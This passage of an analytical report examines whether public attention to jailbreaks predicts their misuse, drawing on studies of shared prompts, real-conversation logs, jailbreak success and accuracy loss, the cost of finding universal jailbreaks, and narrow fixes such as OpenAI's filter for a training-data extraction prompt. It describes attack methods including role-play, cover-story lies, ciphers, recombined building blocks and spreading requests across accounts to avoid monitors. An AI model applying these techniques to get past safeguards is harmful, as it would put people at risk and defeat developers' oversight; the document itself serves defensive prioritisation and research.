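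Pressure was largely responsible for this. Anthropic wrote that the suspension had made clear the need for a common severity standard, and Herrera and Nolan cite a Politico report from 18 June that the company and the government were negotiating such a framework as part of the deal to restore access. But this pressure came from an order that removed a product available, by Anthropic's count, to hundreds of millions of people. A popular post on X exerts far less pressure, and Pliny's post received only a rebuttal. The case also doesn't show that jailbreaks that circulate more are misused more, since Amazon's technique wasn't circulating and no one has produced evidence that an attacker used it.

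Nolan quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, warning that the order might discourage AI companies from being transparent with the government. A company that has seen a private report lead to a shutdown within days has a reason to keep the next one to itself.

An agreed severity scale might have slowed the rush to act, but it wouldn't necessarily have settled the dispute. Anthropic wanted to judge the technique by what it had done in Amazon's tests, while officials worried about what it might do next. Both sides could have used the same scale and still given the technique very different scores for capability gain.

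## Whether public attention tracks misuse and harm

One case, like the suspension of Fable 5, can't show whether people misuse jailbreaks that attract attention more than they misuse others. That takes data on many jailbreaks. Researchers would need to test separately whether attention predicts how often people use a jailbreak with harmful intent and whether it predicts how much harm each use does, because many criminals could try a famous jailbreak and get nothing useful out of it, or a few could do enormous damage with one that nobody discusses.

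### Famous prompts in real conversations

The largest early survey of public jailbreaks, *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared during ChatGPT's first year, from December 2022 to December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources, including Reddit forums, Discord servers and prompt-sharing websites. Users of those sites had labelled 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks.

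Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreaks into 131 families with similar wording. About 91% of the families contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared each of these small families across two sources over 42 days. For the 11 larger families, the averages were 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. These figures are based on posts, so they don't necessarily reflect how many people used each prompt.

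The best public evidence on jailbreak use is *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a collection of just over a million real conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses, gathered between April 2023 and May 2024. The researchers offered free access to OpenAI's models to anyone who agreed to let them publish the conversations. Many of the jailbreaks were exact copies of prompts circulating online. The researchers counted uses of the seven most prominent ones and treated an attempt as successful if content-checking software flagged the model's reply. The last column of this table multiplies uses by success rate.

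| Jailbreak | Uses | Users | Success rate | Successful uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 62% | 2,413 |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 16% | 370 |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 68% | 1,151 |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 66% | 582 |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 61% | 248 |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 38% | 137 |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 71% | 195 |

"Do Anything Now" had by far the most users. But it ranked second in total uses, because the typical Narotica user ran that prompt 18 times and the typical "Do Anything Now" user only four. It ranked fourth in successful uses. Fame was a good guide to how many people would try a jailbreak, but not to how much prohibited material they would get from it.

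However, that last comparison probably understates how harmful the answers to "Do Anything Now" were. The software looked for sexual, violent or hateful language, but people could use the prompt to ask about anything, and the software might not have flagged a calm explanation of how to write ransomware.

Most of this use doesn't look malicious. Several of the prompts have names that advertise erotica, and 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's own filter flagged were sexual. Some of those messages may have been seriously harmful, such as any about real people, but many of the users probably just wanted a chatbot to write something its developer had forbidden. Zhao and colleagues didn't sort the jailbreaks by intent, so their data show how common the jailbreaks were but give little indication of how much of the use was malicious.

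The users weren't typical either. A criminal might avoid a service that publishes conversations, although this one didn't require an account. And because the researchers picked the seven jailbreaks that stood out in their data, we can't tell from their table how many widely posted prompts hardly anyone used. A fairer test would search the conversations for all 1,405 prompts that Shen and colleagues found, compare how often each was posted with how often it was used, and have people judge the intent behind each use. Both teams released their data, so somebody could do this cheaply, though the results would describe the users and models of 2023.

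More recent data are much harder to use. The WildChat collection now runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only conversations from before September 2024 because the later ones include huge, unexplained spikes in activity. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) pools WildChat with other old collections, including conversations from two hacking conferences. It counts a jailbreak as successful when software rates both the user's message and the model's reply as toxic, so it would miss a polite request for malware. The researchers also read samples from the conferences and from a site where people shared their wildest conversations. Most of these were general questions or tests of what the model could do, so counting conversations greatly overstates the number of jailbreak attempts, even where people have come to break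 a model.

### What known attackers typed

Evidence about users with clear harmful intent comes mainly from companies' own investigations. In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), Google's Threat Intelligence Group described how state-backed hackers and other attackers used the company's Gemini model. Some tried to jailbreak it with basic methods or by pasting in publicly available prompts, sometimes adding an instruction to write malware, but these attempts failed. In a November 2025 update, the group described attackers who instead made up a cover story, such as taking part in a hacking competition, and in at least one case this got them useful help.

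The first report supports the claim that attackers, including government-backed ones, copy public prompts. But the copied prompts failed, and a simple lie that needed no published prompt later worked. Google could also report only on the attackers it had identified. A famous prompt is one of the easiest things for a monitor to recognise, so copying may be more common among attackers a company catches than among those it misses.

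### Whether popular jailbreaks succeed more often

The harm a jailbreak does per attempt depends first on whether it works. To test whether jailbreaks work, Shen and colleagues wrote 390 questions that OpenAI's rules barred its models from answering, on 13 subjects from malware to legal advice. They combined each question with each of 55 prompts from the 11 large families and asked each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 attempts per model.

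GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions with no jailbreak, 68.5% with prompts from the large families, and 64.4% with a sample of 129 prompts from the small ones. The figures for large and small families were 64% and 62% on malware, and 52% and 53% on illegal activity. A developer could have learned almost nothing about how often a jailbreak worked from how far it had spread.

Popularity better predicted which jailbreaks were exceptionally effective. Of the 55 prompts from large families, 15 (27%) worked more than 95% of the time, compared with 16 of the 129 others (12%). Shen and colleagues suggest that people share and adapt a prompt more once they know it works, which would explain this pattern. But the advantage disappeared on the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in November 2023, where the prompts from large families worked 10% of the time and the obscure ones 16%.

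Attackers' own preferences are a weak guide too. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorted the attacks from a red-teaming contest into seven broad types. Just over half of the conversations relied on role-play or fiction, but a different type had the highest success rate, 17%.

### Whether the answers are any use

A model can stop refusing and still give a useless answer. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that existing tests greatly overstated how effective jailbreaks were compared with human judgments. One reason was that jailbreaks that bypassed a model's safety training also tended to make it less capable.

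In their own test, a language model grades each answer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces the instructions, which have the grader judge whether the model refused and rate how convincing and specific its answer was, each from 1 to 5. The grader must choose the higher score when in doubt, so a low score is fairly strong evidence that an answer was poor. A high score is weaker evidence that an answer was good, because a convincing answer can be wrong.

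Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to check whether the answers were correct. Judging a bomb recipe takes an expert, so they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers instead:

1. They took 1,000 questions each from sets on biology and school maths, along with some competition maths problems, and measured how many a model got right.
2. They instructed or retrained the model to refuse that subject.
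3. They used eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals and marked the answers.

The researchers couldn't retrain Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they reworded maths problems to mention things like bombs and drug trafficking, which made the model refuse most of them. The rewording itself might have confused the model, so they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form.

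They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of a model's accuracy that a jailbreak destroys:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

The second accuracy covers only questions that the jailbroken model answered, so refusals don't affect it.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, normally got 94% of the school maths problems right. One jailbreak reduced that accuracy by 91%, to about 8%, while others barely changed it. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two jailbreaks got past the refusals more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%. The researchers found no clear relationship between how often a jailbreak worked and how good its answers were. A viral screenshot of a model complying is therefore poor evidence that the user got anything of value.

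Newer models have weakened the argument that developers can therefore relax about many jailbreaks. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's models, using harmless biology questions as a stand-in for questions about weapons. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when given the most time to think.

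Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced the accuracy of larger models about as much as that of smaller ones. They compared three sizes of Llama 3.1, and the benefit of size may appear only in more capable models. Many of the 28 jailbreaks also disguised the question with a cipher, and the weaker models often failed because they couldn't decode it.

One machine-generated attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. In a test with 25 harmful biology requests, it got past Anthropic's classifiers between 92% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. The four researchers, who all work at Anthropic, concluded that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable. The result is more credible because it is unflattering to the company.

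Some jailbreaks still reduce a model's performance. Across all five models, the average loss was 22% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary experiment, the loss averaged 40% when a version of Opus 4.6 carried out a longer biology task by itself. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also can't get past Anthropic's current classifiers.

None of these studies compared popular jailbreaks with obscure ones, so they don't directly show whether public attention predicts the quality of a jailbreak's answers. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks that added more text to a question tended to reduce accuracy more. A short prompt might therefore give better answers than an elaborate one, and it would also be easier to share. This is speculative, but it is a reason not to assume that a jailbreak is harmless because it is simple and popular.

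### Viral posts with no jailbreak behind them

Sometimes a widely publicized jailbreak may not exist. In spring 2026, posts on LinkedIn and Instagram claimed that users had gotten McDonald's customer-service chatbot to debug code, so they could avoid paying for a Claude subscription. According to a summary on X quoted by Fast Company, the claim received 1.6 million views and 30,000 likes. The Instagram posts all used the same image as proof. A source familiar with the matter told the magazine that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit and that the images were probably fraudulent.

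A nearly identical story about the restaurant chain Chipotle had gone viral in March. A company spokeswoman said that somebody had faked the image with Photoshop, and that the chatbot did not use generative AI and could not write code.

Both companies have an interest in denying that their chatbots misbehaved, and the McDonald's source is anonymous. Chipotle's denial is more persuasive because it is specific, and a chatbot that doesn't use generative AI can't be prompted to write code. If both denials are true, more than a million views went to claimed jailbreaks that never worked and caused no harm. Even if the McDonald's jailbreak was real, the damage would mostly have been a larger computing bill.

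Fast Company contrasts these posts with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. Researchers got Rufus to list places to buy dangerous chemicals, and Reddit users worked out how to use the model behind it for free. The magazine doesn't say how many people saw those findings, so the comparison shows only that real jailbreaks of company chatbots exist alongside the fakes.

A developer's staff can check a screenshot of a conversation against their logs, but journalists and officials can't, so faked screenshots are more likely to distort the pressure on a company than the company's own view of the danger.

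### How well attention predicts software attacks

Software security has better data on this question because researchers can compare the attention a flaw received with lists of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Precision is the share of popular flaws that attackers exploited, and recall is the share of exploited flaws that were popular. Defenders who prioritize popular flaws waste effort on false alarms when precision is low and miss attacks when recall is low.

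In the Twitter data of Sabottke and colleagues, 7% of flaws with at least 50 tweets were exploited, and these made up just over half of all exploited flaws. The GitHub measure counts people's interest in projects about exploiting a flaw, and 43% of flaws that scored 12 or more on it were exploited.

How good its recall was depends on which exploited flaws count. Akhoundali and colleagues summarise their results with the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number between 0 and 1:

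$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

They report an F1 score of about 0.51, counting only flaws that had at least one GitHub project. Attackers had exploited 1,398 of these flaws, and 873 of those scored 12 or more, a recall of 62%. But attackers had exploited 4,610 flaws in total, most of which had no project. When all of these are counted, recall falls to 19% and the F1 score to 0.26. The lower figures are more relevant to defenders, who also have to worry about flaws that have no project.

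Popularity was a much better guide to the flaws used by ransomware gangs. Akhoundali and colleagues compiled a list of 141 such flaws, and 91 of them (65%) scored 12 or more. Ransomware attacks can do a great deal of damage, so this is some of the best evidence that attention can track harm as well as use. However, the link may be partly an illusion, because the list comes from public reporting, which may favour famous flaws, and some of the interest on GitHub may have followed the attacks.

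More severe flaws also received slightly more attention. Among flaws catalogued since 2018, 1.4% of the least severe had a GitHub project, compared with 7.5% of the most severe. The overall association was weak, at 0.1 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

For comparison, Akhoundali and colleagues cite earlier research on the part of the standard severity rating that describes how easily attackers can exploit a flaw. The precision of that part never exceeded about 19%. A count of interested programmers was more precise than this expert rating, though the two studies used different data.

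In all these figures, a flaw that attackers used once counts the same as one they used a million times. The studies therefore show only that attention helps predict whether attackers will ever use a flaw. A developer choosing between two jailbreaks that are both in use needs to predict how often attackers will use each one, which is harder.

### What the other measures miss

A developer has several other sources of evidence about misuse, and each has its own blind spots.

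| Source | What it shows best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Public circulation | How many people could have a technique | Private use, intent and harm |
| Developer's logs | How often people use a known technique | Successful misuse that looks innocent, and use of other companies' models |
| Account bans | Users whom staff judged to be breaking the rules | Anyone the company hasn't caught |
| Threat intelligence | Who the attackers are and what they want | Unknown groups and very recent attacks |
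| Private reports | What a technique can do before it spreads | Whether anyone is misusing it |

Logs are the only source on this list that directly counts uses. They would show if a small group was responsible for most uses, as with the 211 people who used Narotica 3,903 times. A count of posts or views can't distinguish such a group from thousands of curious people who each try a prompt once.

The number of bans depends on how hard a company looks for misuse. If it doubles its team of investigators, bans may rise even if misuse doesn't. An attacker with ten accounts can also add ten bans to the total. Bans are better evidence of which kinds of misuse staff have confirmed than of how common each kind is.

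Developers can learn most about intent and harm from threat intelligence, because investigators follow an attacker's activity beyond a single conversation. But it is slow and incomplete even in software security, which has had decades to develop it. The US government's list of exploited flaws contained 1,513 entries when Akhoundali and colleagues collected their data, a third of the number they found by combining several lists. Flaws that attackers exploit at a weekend can take two or three extra days to appear. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System team, which has access to private data, had found 12,243 exploited flaws, so more than half may be missing from public lists. Attackers may therefore have exploited some of the popular flaws that look like false alarms without public researchers noticing.

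Private reports have almost the opposite strengths to circulation. A good report lets staff measure what a jailbreak can do before it causes any harm, but it doesn't show how many attackers have the technique. The reports a company receives also depend on what it pays for, so a company that rewards only weapons-related jailbreaks will hear less about fraud, however common it is.

Developers can estimate how many people maliciously use a jailbreak, including those not yet found, by comparing two lists of malicious users. Suppose staff find 60 in the logs, outside investigators find 40, and 12 people are on both lists. Staff found 12 of the investigators' 40, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all malicious users, the total is about 200, although the two lists contain only 88 different people. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. It assumes that attackers found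 by one group are no more likely to be found by the other. If both groups mostly find careless attackers, the true total is higher. View counts can't be used this way because they don't identify malicious users.

### Whether circulation is the "best available" sign

Outsiders can't see a company's logs, so a prompt's circulation, meaning how many people have obtained it, may be their best evidence of misuse. A developer can also check its logs. When somebody first publishes a working prompt, the logs may contain few uses or none, and circulation is probably the best early warning. Within a few days, the logs will usually be a better guide to how often people are using the prompt, though they will still miss some successful attacks.

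Testing a jailbreak measures its harm per use better than circulation does. A developer can run the jailbreak on difficult questions and mark the answers, much as Nikolić and colleagues did. Staff can do this in a day or two, and the result doesn't depend on what anyone has posted. The evidence therefore favours judging how dangerous a jailbreak's results are separately from how many people can get it, as CNAS recommends.

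Defenders of using circulation to set priorities can reasonably argue that it predicts how many people will try a jailbreak, since "Do Anything Now" was both the most famous jailbreak in WildChat and the one with the most users. Their claim that circulation also tracks malicious use is much weaker. It is plausible, and the software data support it, but neither of the large studies of jailbreak prompts measured intent.

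Circulation is also becoming harder to measure. X ended free access to its data in February 2023, and Reddit restricted access that July. GitHub recently stopped letting people see which users have bookmarked a project, so researchers can no longer avoid counting the same user more than once. People who share jailbreaks also move between platforms. Until August 2023, most of the prompts Shen and colleagues collected came from Reddit and Discord, but from September more than three quarters came from prompt-sharing websites. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts publicly, so that developers wouldn't notice them. One family of prompts that started on Discord took 109 days to reach prompt-sharing websites and 142 to reach Reddit, so anyone counting posts only on those sites would have missed it for the first 109 days.

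Developers could answer much of the question of whether public attention tracks misuse, because they hold the usage logs and can count public posts. A company could take the last 50 jailbreaks it fixed, rank them by how widely they had circulated before the fix, and rank them again by confirmed malicious uses over the same period. It could then publish how closely the two rankings agreed without revealing any prompts.

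## Attacks that are never made public

A company that compared its last 50 fixes with public posts would learn nothing about the jailbreaks it never found. Critics of fixing the most visible jailbreaks first believe that the most serious misuse depends on these undisclosed attacks. Supporters can accept that such attacks exist, since they only need to argue that most serious attackers make do with publicly known jailbreaks.

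### Why finders keep quiet

Some people who discover a new jailbreak keep it secret so that they can use it before AI companies fix it, according to *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a spring 2026 New York Times article published in The Spokesman-Review. The article gives no estimate of how many people do this.

Other finders would report a jailbreak if it were easier. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that testing a model for harmful answers breaks developers' usage rules, and that the legal protections for security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. When OpenAI offered a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, a commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News wrote that the subject suited their interests but that a non-disclosure agreement was a lot to ask. Anthropic has warned that malicious finders might sell jailbreaks on a black market if they have no well-paid,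 legitimate way to report them, but its own programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing.

A developer can encourage researchers to report jailbreaks by offering better terms for reporting. A researcher who gives up on reporting does no harm personally, but the weakness remains for someone else to find. Better terms won't persuade a ransomware gang to hand over a technique it is using.

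Private collections of jailbreaks can also be large. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in July 2026 and published none of them in usable form. It sent the details to the developers before publishing its results, but a criminal group with the same skills could have built a similar collection and told nobody.

### What it costs to find one

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a technical report, describes how FAR.AI's testers built their collection of jailbreaks and what each one cost. They started with 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from published research, code sites and online forums. These can combine in more than 100 million ways. The testers tried 1,000 random combinations on each of four leading models, plus 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. Combinations that passed two short rounds of testing went on to a full set of 72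 harmful questions in one field, where they had to meet FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold for a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
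| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The averages for the two weaker models are the total spent on testing divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Many of those jailbreaks were near-copies of each other, so the average may understate the cost for someone who needs only one. Timm and colleagues made a second estimate that accounts for the near-copies and for the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a simple average of 24 dollars for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5 and a second estimate of 206 dollars. The order of the models stayed the same whichever assumptions the testers used.

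The figure for the two stronger models is a statistical minimum, because none of the 1,000 combinations tried worked. If the true success rate were three in 1,000, the chance of that happening would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers could therefore be 95% confident that the true rate was lower, and they calculated what a search would cost at three in 1,000.

All these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They include the fee that each company charges per query, so a more expensive model looks somewhat harder to break. The random search also found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, including the two weak ones. The testers checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct, so some of the 448 jailbreaks may produce answers that sound confident but are wrong.

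The result for the stronger models is easy to overstate, because FAR.AI used only attacks it had written in advance and left out methods that adjust an attack according to the model's responses. Those methods take more resources to run but can be particularly effective against well-defended models. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks. The UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in it within hours, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy.

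A few hours of an expert team's time could easily cost less than 14,000 dollars, but most attackers don't have such a team. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies said that his colleagues had spent two years developing attacks and had broken every model they tried. Skill also mattered in FAR.AI's tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro, where 46% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with under 2% of the random ones.

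### How higher costs change who holds them

Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in ten minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours to break the second. He attributed such improvements mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, and only slightly to models becoming more capable.

As safeguards improve, public prompts are likely to stop working first, because developers can collect them and train against them. That leaves attackers who can build new jailbreaks. Suppose 1,000 curious people would each spend up to 50 dollars on a jailbreak, 100 fraudsters would each spend up to 1,000, and five state hacking teams would each spend up to 100,000. If a jailbreak costs 30 dollars to find, all 1,105 can have one, and state teams make up less than 1% of them. At 300 dollars, the curious people drop out, and at 14,000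 dollars, only the state teams are left.

The developer has done well in this example, since 1,100 potential attackers have gone. But it would now learn almost nothing from public posts about the attackers who remain, and each of them has more reason to keep a jailbreak secret because it would be so hard to replace. How widely a jailbreak circulates therefore becomes a worse guide to serious misuse as a model's defences improve, even while total misuse falls.

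Sharing could weaken this effect. Fifty criminals who split the cost of a $14,000 jailbreak would pay $280 each. Each would also have to trust the other 49, and an investigator who got into the group could pass the technique to the developer.

Capable actors can also avoid the cost of breaking Fable 5 by using another model. A state team that wants help with routine code has no reason to attack it when Grok 4.5 costs $58 to break. The team could also strip the safeguards from an open model. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told the Times that removing safeguards had been very complicated a year earlier and that people could now do it from a phone.

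An expensive private jailbreak is worth having only for work that cheaper alternatives can't do. Capable actors therefore probably hold fewer secret jailbreaks of the best-defended models than their skills would allow, which weakens the critics' argument. But the ones they do hold are likely to offer a large capability gain, which supports it.

### What organised groups have used

In the best-known case, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude to try to break into roughly 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic discovered the campaign through its own monitoring and reported it in November 2025. The company said the hackers lied to the model about who they were and what the work was for. They seem to have devised the deception themselves, so counting publicly shared prompts would not have revealed it.

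But lying to a model about one's purpose was already a well-known technique. In spring 2026 researchers at the security firm LayerX found that a few plain sentences of this kind would still get Claude to attack a computer network. They told Anthropic, and weeks later the loophole was still open. The Times noted that closing it might also stop companies from testing their own defences. The difficulty here was telling attackers from defenders, which Anthropic couldn't solve just by learning about the technique.

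The Russian case is less informative. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks, but not whether the criminals copied them, bought them or wrote their own, so the case doesn't show whether criminals keep their jailbreaks secret.

The fullest account of an organised group comes from Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, who interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in northeastern Nigeria, and its Islamic State-aligned faction, ISWAP. They included mid-level commanders and technical specialists. ADF Magazine quotes her finding that users had got around some safeguards. The Decoder reports that both factions set up their own AI units.

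CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI*, which relays reporting by The New Humanitarian, describes initial training through transnational jihadist networks, followed by teams of trusted members such as bomb-makers and engineers. It is unknown where the trainers got their jailbreaks. They may have copied them from a public forum, in which case only the teaching was private. This is quite plausible because the interviewees were last involved in 2024, when public prompts worked more often than they do now.

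Some of ISWAP's uses of AI probably needed no jailbreak. The Decoder describes how the group used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film, so that fighters could clear the trenches around military bases. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. Models are unlikely to refuse a question about motorcycle jumps, so fixing every jailbreak would not have prevented this use.

No one has shown that any of these cases depended on a viral prompt, which weakens the claim that most serious misuse is copied from public sources. Google did catch state-backed hackers pasting in published prompts, but those attempts failed. Nor has anyone shown that any of the groups relied on a technique that would have surprised the developer. The evidence best fits the view that serious attackers write their own prompts using ideas that are already public. Timm and colleagues likewise adapted public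 jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of the famous ones. If attackers do the same, a developer that studies how public jailbreaks work will also learn a good deal about private ones.

The three cases are also a poor sample. The Chinese campaign is known because a monitor caught it, and the Nigerian one because members left the group and agreed to talk. A group that evades the monitors and keeps its members loyal would not appear in either kind of evidence. Attacks can also take a long time to become public. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* dates Juelich's report to 10 July 2026, about two years after her interviewees had left.

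### How often two people find the same flaw

Fixing the jailbreaks that researchers report can also stop attacks the developer never learns about, but only where attackers have found the same jailbreaks. Security researchers call this overlap the rediscovery rate and have tried to measure it for ordinary software.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017), of the research organisation RAND, studied a private stockpile of more than 200 exploits for undisclosed flaws. They estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year. The flaws stayed secret for nearly seven years on average. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) got a much higher figure in *Taking Stock*, estimating that 15% to 20% of flaws had at least two independent finders within a year. They looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in browsers,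 phone software and a widely used encryption library.

At a constant 5.7% a year, a secret flaw has an 84% chance of lasting three years, compared with between 51% and 61% at yearly rates of 15% to 20%. The estimates differ partly because the studies measured different things. Bug hunters who search the same popular programs for the same rewards will often find the same flaws, while a private stockpile may contain flaws that few other people would find. The RAND figure also excludes cases where a second group found the flaw and kept it secret, so it understates how often someone else has it.

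No equivalent figure exists for jailbreaks, and the rate probably varies greatly between models because it should depend on how many working jailbreaks each model has. Suppose a model's jailbreaks are all equally easy to find, an attacker has one of them at random, and the developer fixes 50 that researchers have reported. The chance that the attacker's jailbreak is among those fixed is 5% if the model has 1,000 jailbreaks and 50% if it has 100.

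Fixing reported jailbreaks protects best against secret ones when the model is already well defended. On a model like Grok 4.5, where FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks in a small sample of combinations, an attacker who lost one could soon find another, so only fixes that block a whole class of jailbreaks would help much.

### Estimating what is missing from every list

A developer can estimate how many techniques it hasn't seen by comparing two lists, just as it can with malicious users. Suppose its own red team has found 40 techniques that work on a model, outside researchers have found 30, and 12 are on both lists. If the two groups searched independently, the total is

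$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100$$

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of techniques on both. The lists contain 58 different techniques between them, so about 42 are on neither.

The estimate of 100 is too low if both groups tend to find the same easy techniques. Suppose the model has 60 easy techniques and 240 hard ones. The red team finds 30 of the easy ones and the outsiders find 24, and since each group finds about half, they overlap on 12. The red team also finds ten hard techniques and the outsiders six, with none in common because there are so many. The lists still have 40 and 30 entries and share 12, so the estimate is still 100, but the true total is 300 and 242 techniques are on neither list.

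If the estimate is wrong, it is most likely too low, and the techniques it misses are the ones a capable actor would be most likely to hold. But it can also be too high. If one list comes from a bounty programme that requires secrecy and the other from people who refuse those terms, the two groups may use different methods, and their lists may overlap less than they would by chance. With six shared techniques instead of 12, lists of the same length would imply a total of 200.

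The estimate also depends on when two prompts count as the same technique. Timm and colleagues faced a similar problem when estimating costs, and measured the similarity of two jailbreaks by the building blocks they shared. If two jailbreaks have four blocks each and share three, they use five different blocks altogether, so their similarity is three fifths, or 0.6. A developer could treat jailbreaks above some level of similarity as one technique. A stricter definition would make the lists overlap less and the estimated total larger, so the developer should choose the definition before seeing the result.

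Even a perfect count of techniques would not measure how often anyone uses them. It is possible that nobody has ever tried the 42 missing techniques, or that a single state team is using one of them every day.

### Putting the search in the queue

A developer can search for undisclosed jailbreaks, and it can decide whether to do so before repairing a public one by comparing how much harm each task would prevent per day of work. Undisclosed attacks can therefore be a reason to delay a public repair, even though the developer can't fix a jailbreak until it knows about it.

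In the invented example, fixing the obscene verse prompt prevented 900 dollars of harm per day of work, and the 20-day fix for the forum's ransomware technique prevented 360,000 dollars of harm in total. Suppose the developer doesn't know about the ransomware technique, and a 20-day search has a one in ten chance of finding something equally bad. The expected benefit is 36,000 dollars, and the expected work is 22 days, because one search in ten leads to another 20 days of repairs. The search therefore prevents about 1,640 dollars of harm per day of work, so it should come before fixing the verse prompt. It should still come well after fixing any known technique as harmful as the ransomware one.

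The search is the better choice only if its chance of success is above about 5%. A developer can't know that chance in advance, but it can record what its searches find. Without such a record, it will usually choose to fix the public jailbreak instead, because the benefits of fixing something visible are much easier to explain to a manager.

Attackers also have to search for jailbreaks, which may make the company's own search easier. On a model as well defended as Fable 5, fewer than three in every 1,000 of FAR.AI's combinations would work. An attacker who tried them at random would need at least 333 attempts on average and, with eight test questions per attempt, would send the company about 2,700 harmful requests before finding a jailbreak. Most of the attempts would fail, and monitors are best at catching failed attempts. The company should therefore be able to detect someone developing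 a jailbreak on its servers, even if it may not see the finished one.

Attackers can reduce the risk of detection by spreading requests over many accounts or practising on a weaker model first. In HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich urges companies to test their models against trained groups that share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back. A red team that works through one approved account doesn't test whether staff would notice such a group.

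The developer may not need to find the attacker's exact jailbreak either. On the two weak models, FAR.AI's random search and its expert succeeded most in the same fields, with a correlation of 0.93 across ten pairings of model and field, although the expert's attacks were far more effective. A developer could run a cheap automated search to find where its safeguards are weakest, and strengthen them there against private attacks. The evidence is limited because both searches used the same 67 building blocks and only one expert took part. An attacker with an entirely new idea might succeed in different fields.

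## What publicity does to the speed and reach of fixes

The choice between fixing the latest public jailbreak and searching for hidden ones depends partly on how much the fix would achieve. A fix that covers a whole class of attacks may also stop some that capable actors have kept secret, which a narrow fix rarely does. Critics expect public pressure to produce narrow fixes and to pull engineers away from more important work. There is a fair amount of evidence about how broadly fixes work, but much less about what engineers would otherwise have done.

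### Blocking an exploit without removing the weakness

One of the best-documented narrow fixes began with a private report. In July 2023, researchers noticed that an odd but simple prompt could make ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and print text it had memorised in training. They spent about 200 dollars on queries and recovered several megabytes of this text. One answer included a real person's email address and phone number. The researchers sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on 30 August, waited the 90 days standard in software security, and published on 28 November.

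The blog post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* distinguishes a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a system, from an exploit, which is an attack that uses the flaw. The flaw was that the model had memorised a lot of its training data and could be made to depart from its usual behaviour. The exploit was one kind of prompt, which OpenAI could easily filter out, but very different prompts might exploit the same flaw. The researchers thought that people who are shown an exploit tend to make the smallest change that stops it.

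OpenAI had blocked the prompt by the time the paper came out. A reporter who tried it for 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* got a refusal. But in January 2024 two engineers at the file-storage company Dropbox found that the filter recognised only one form of the prompt. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) describes how a close variant got past the filter and extracted memorised text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The engineers told OpenAI on 24 January, and by 29 January the filter blocked the variant too.

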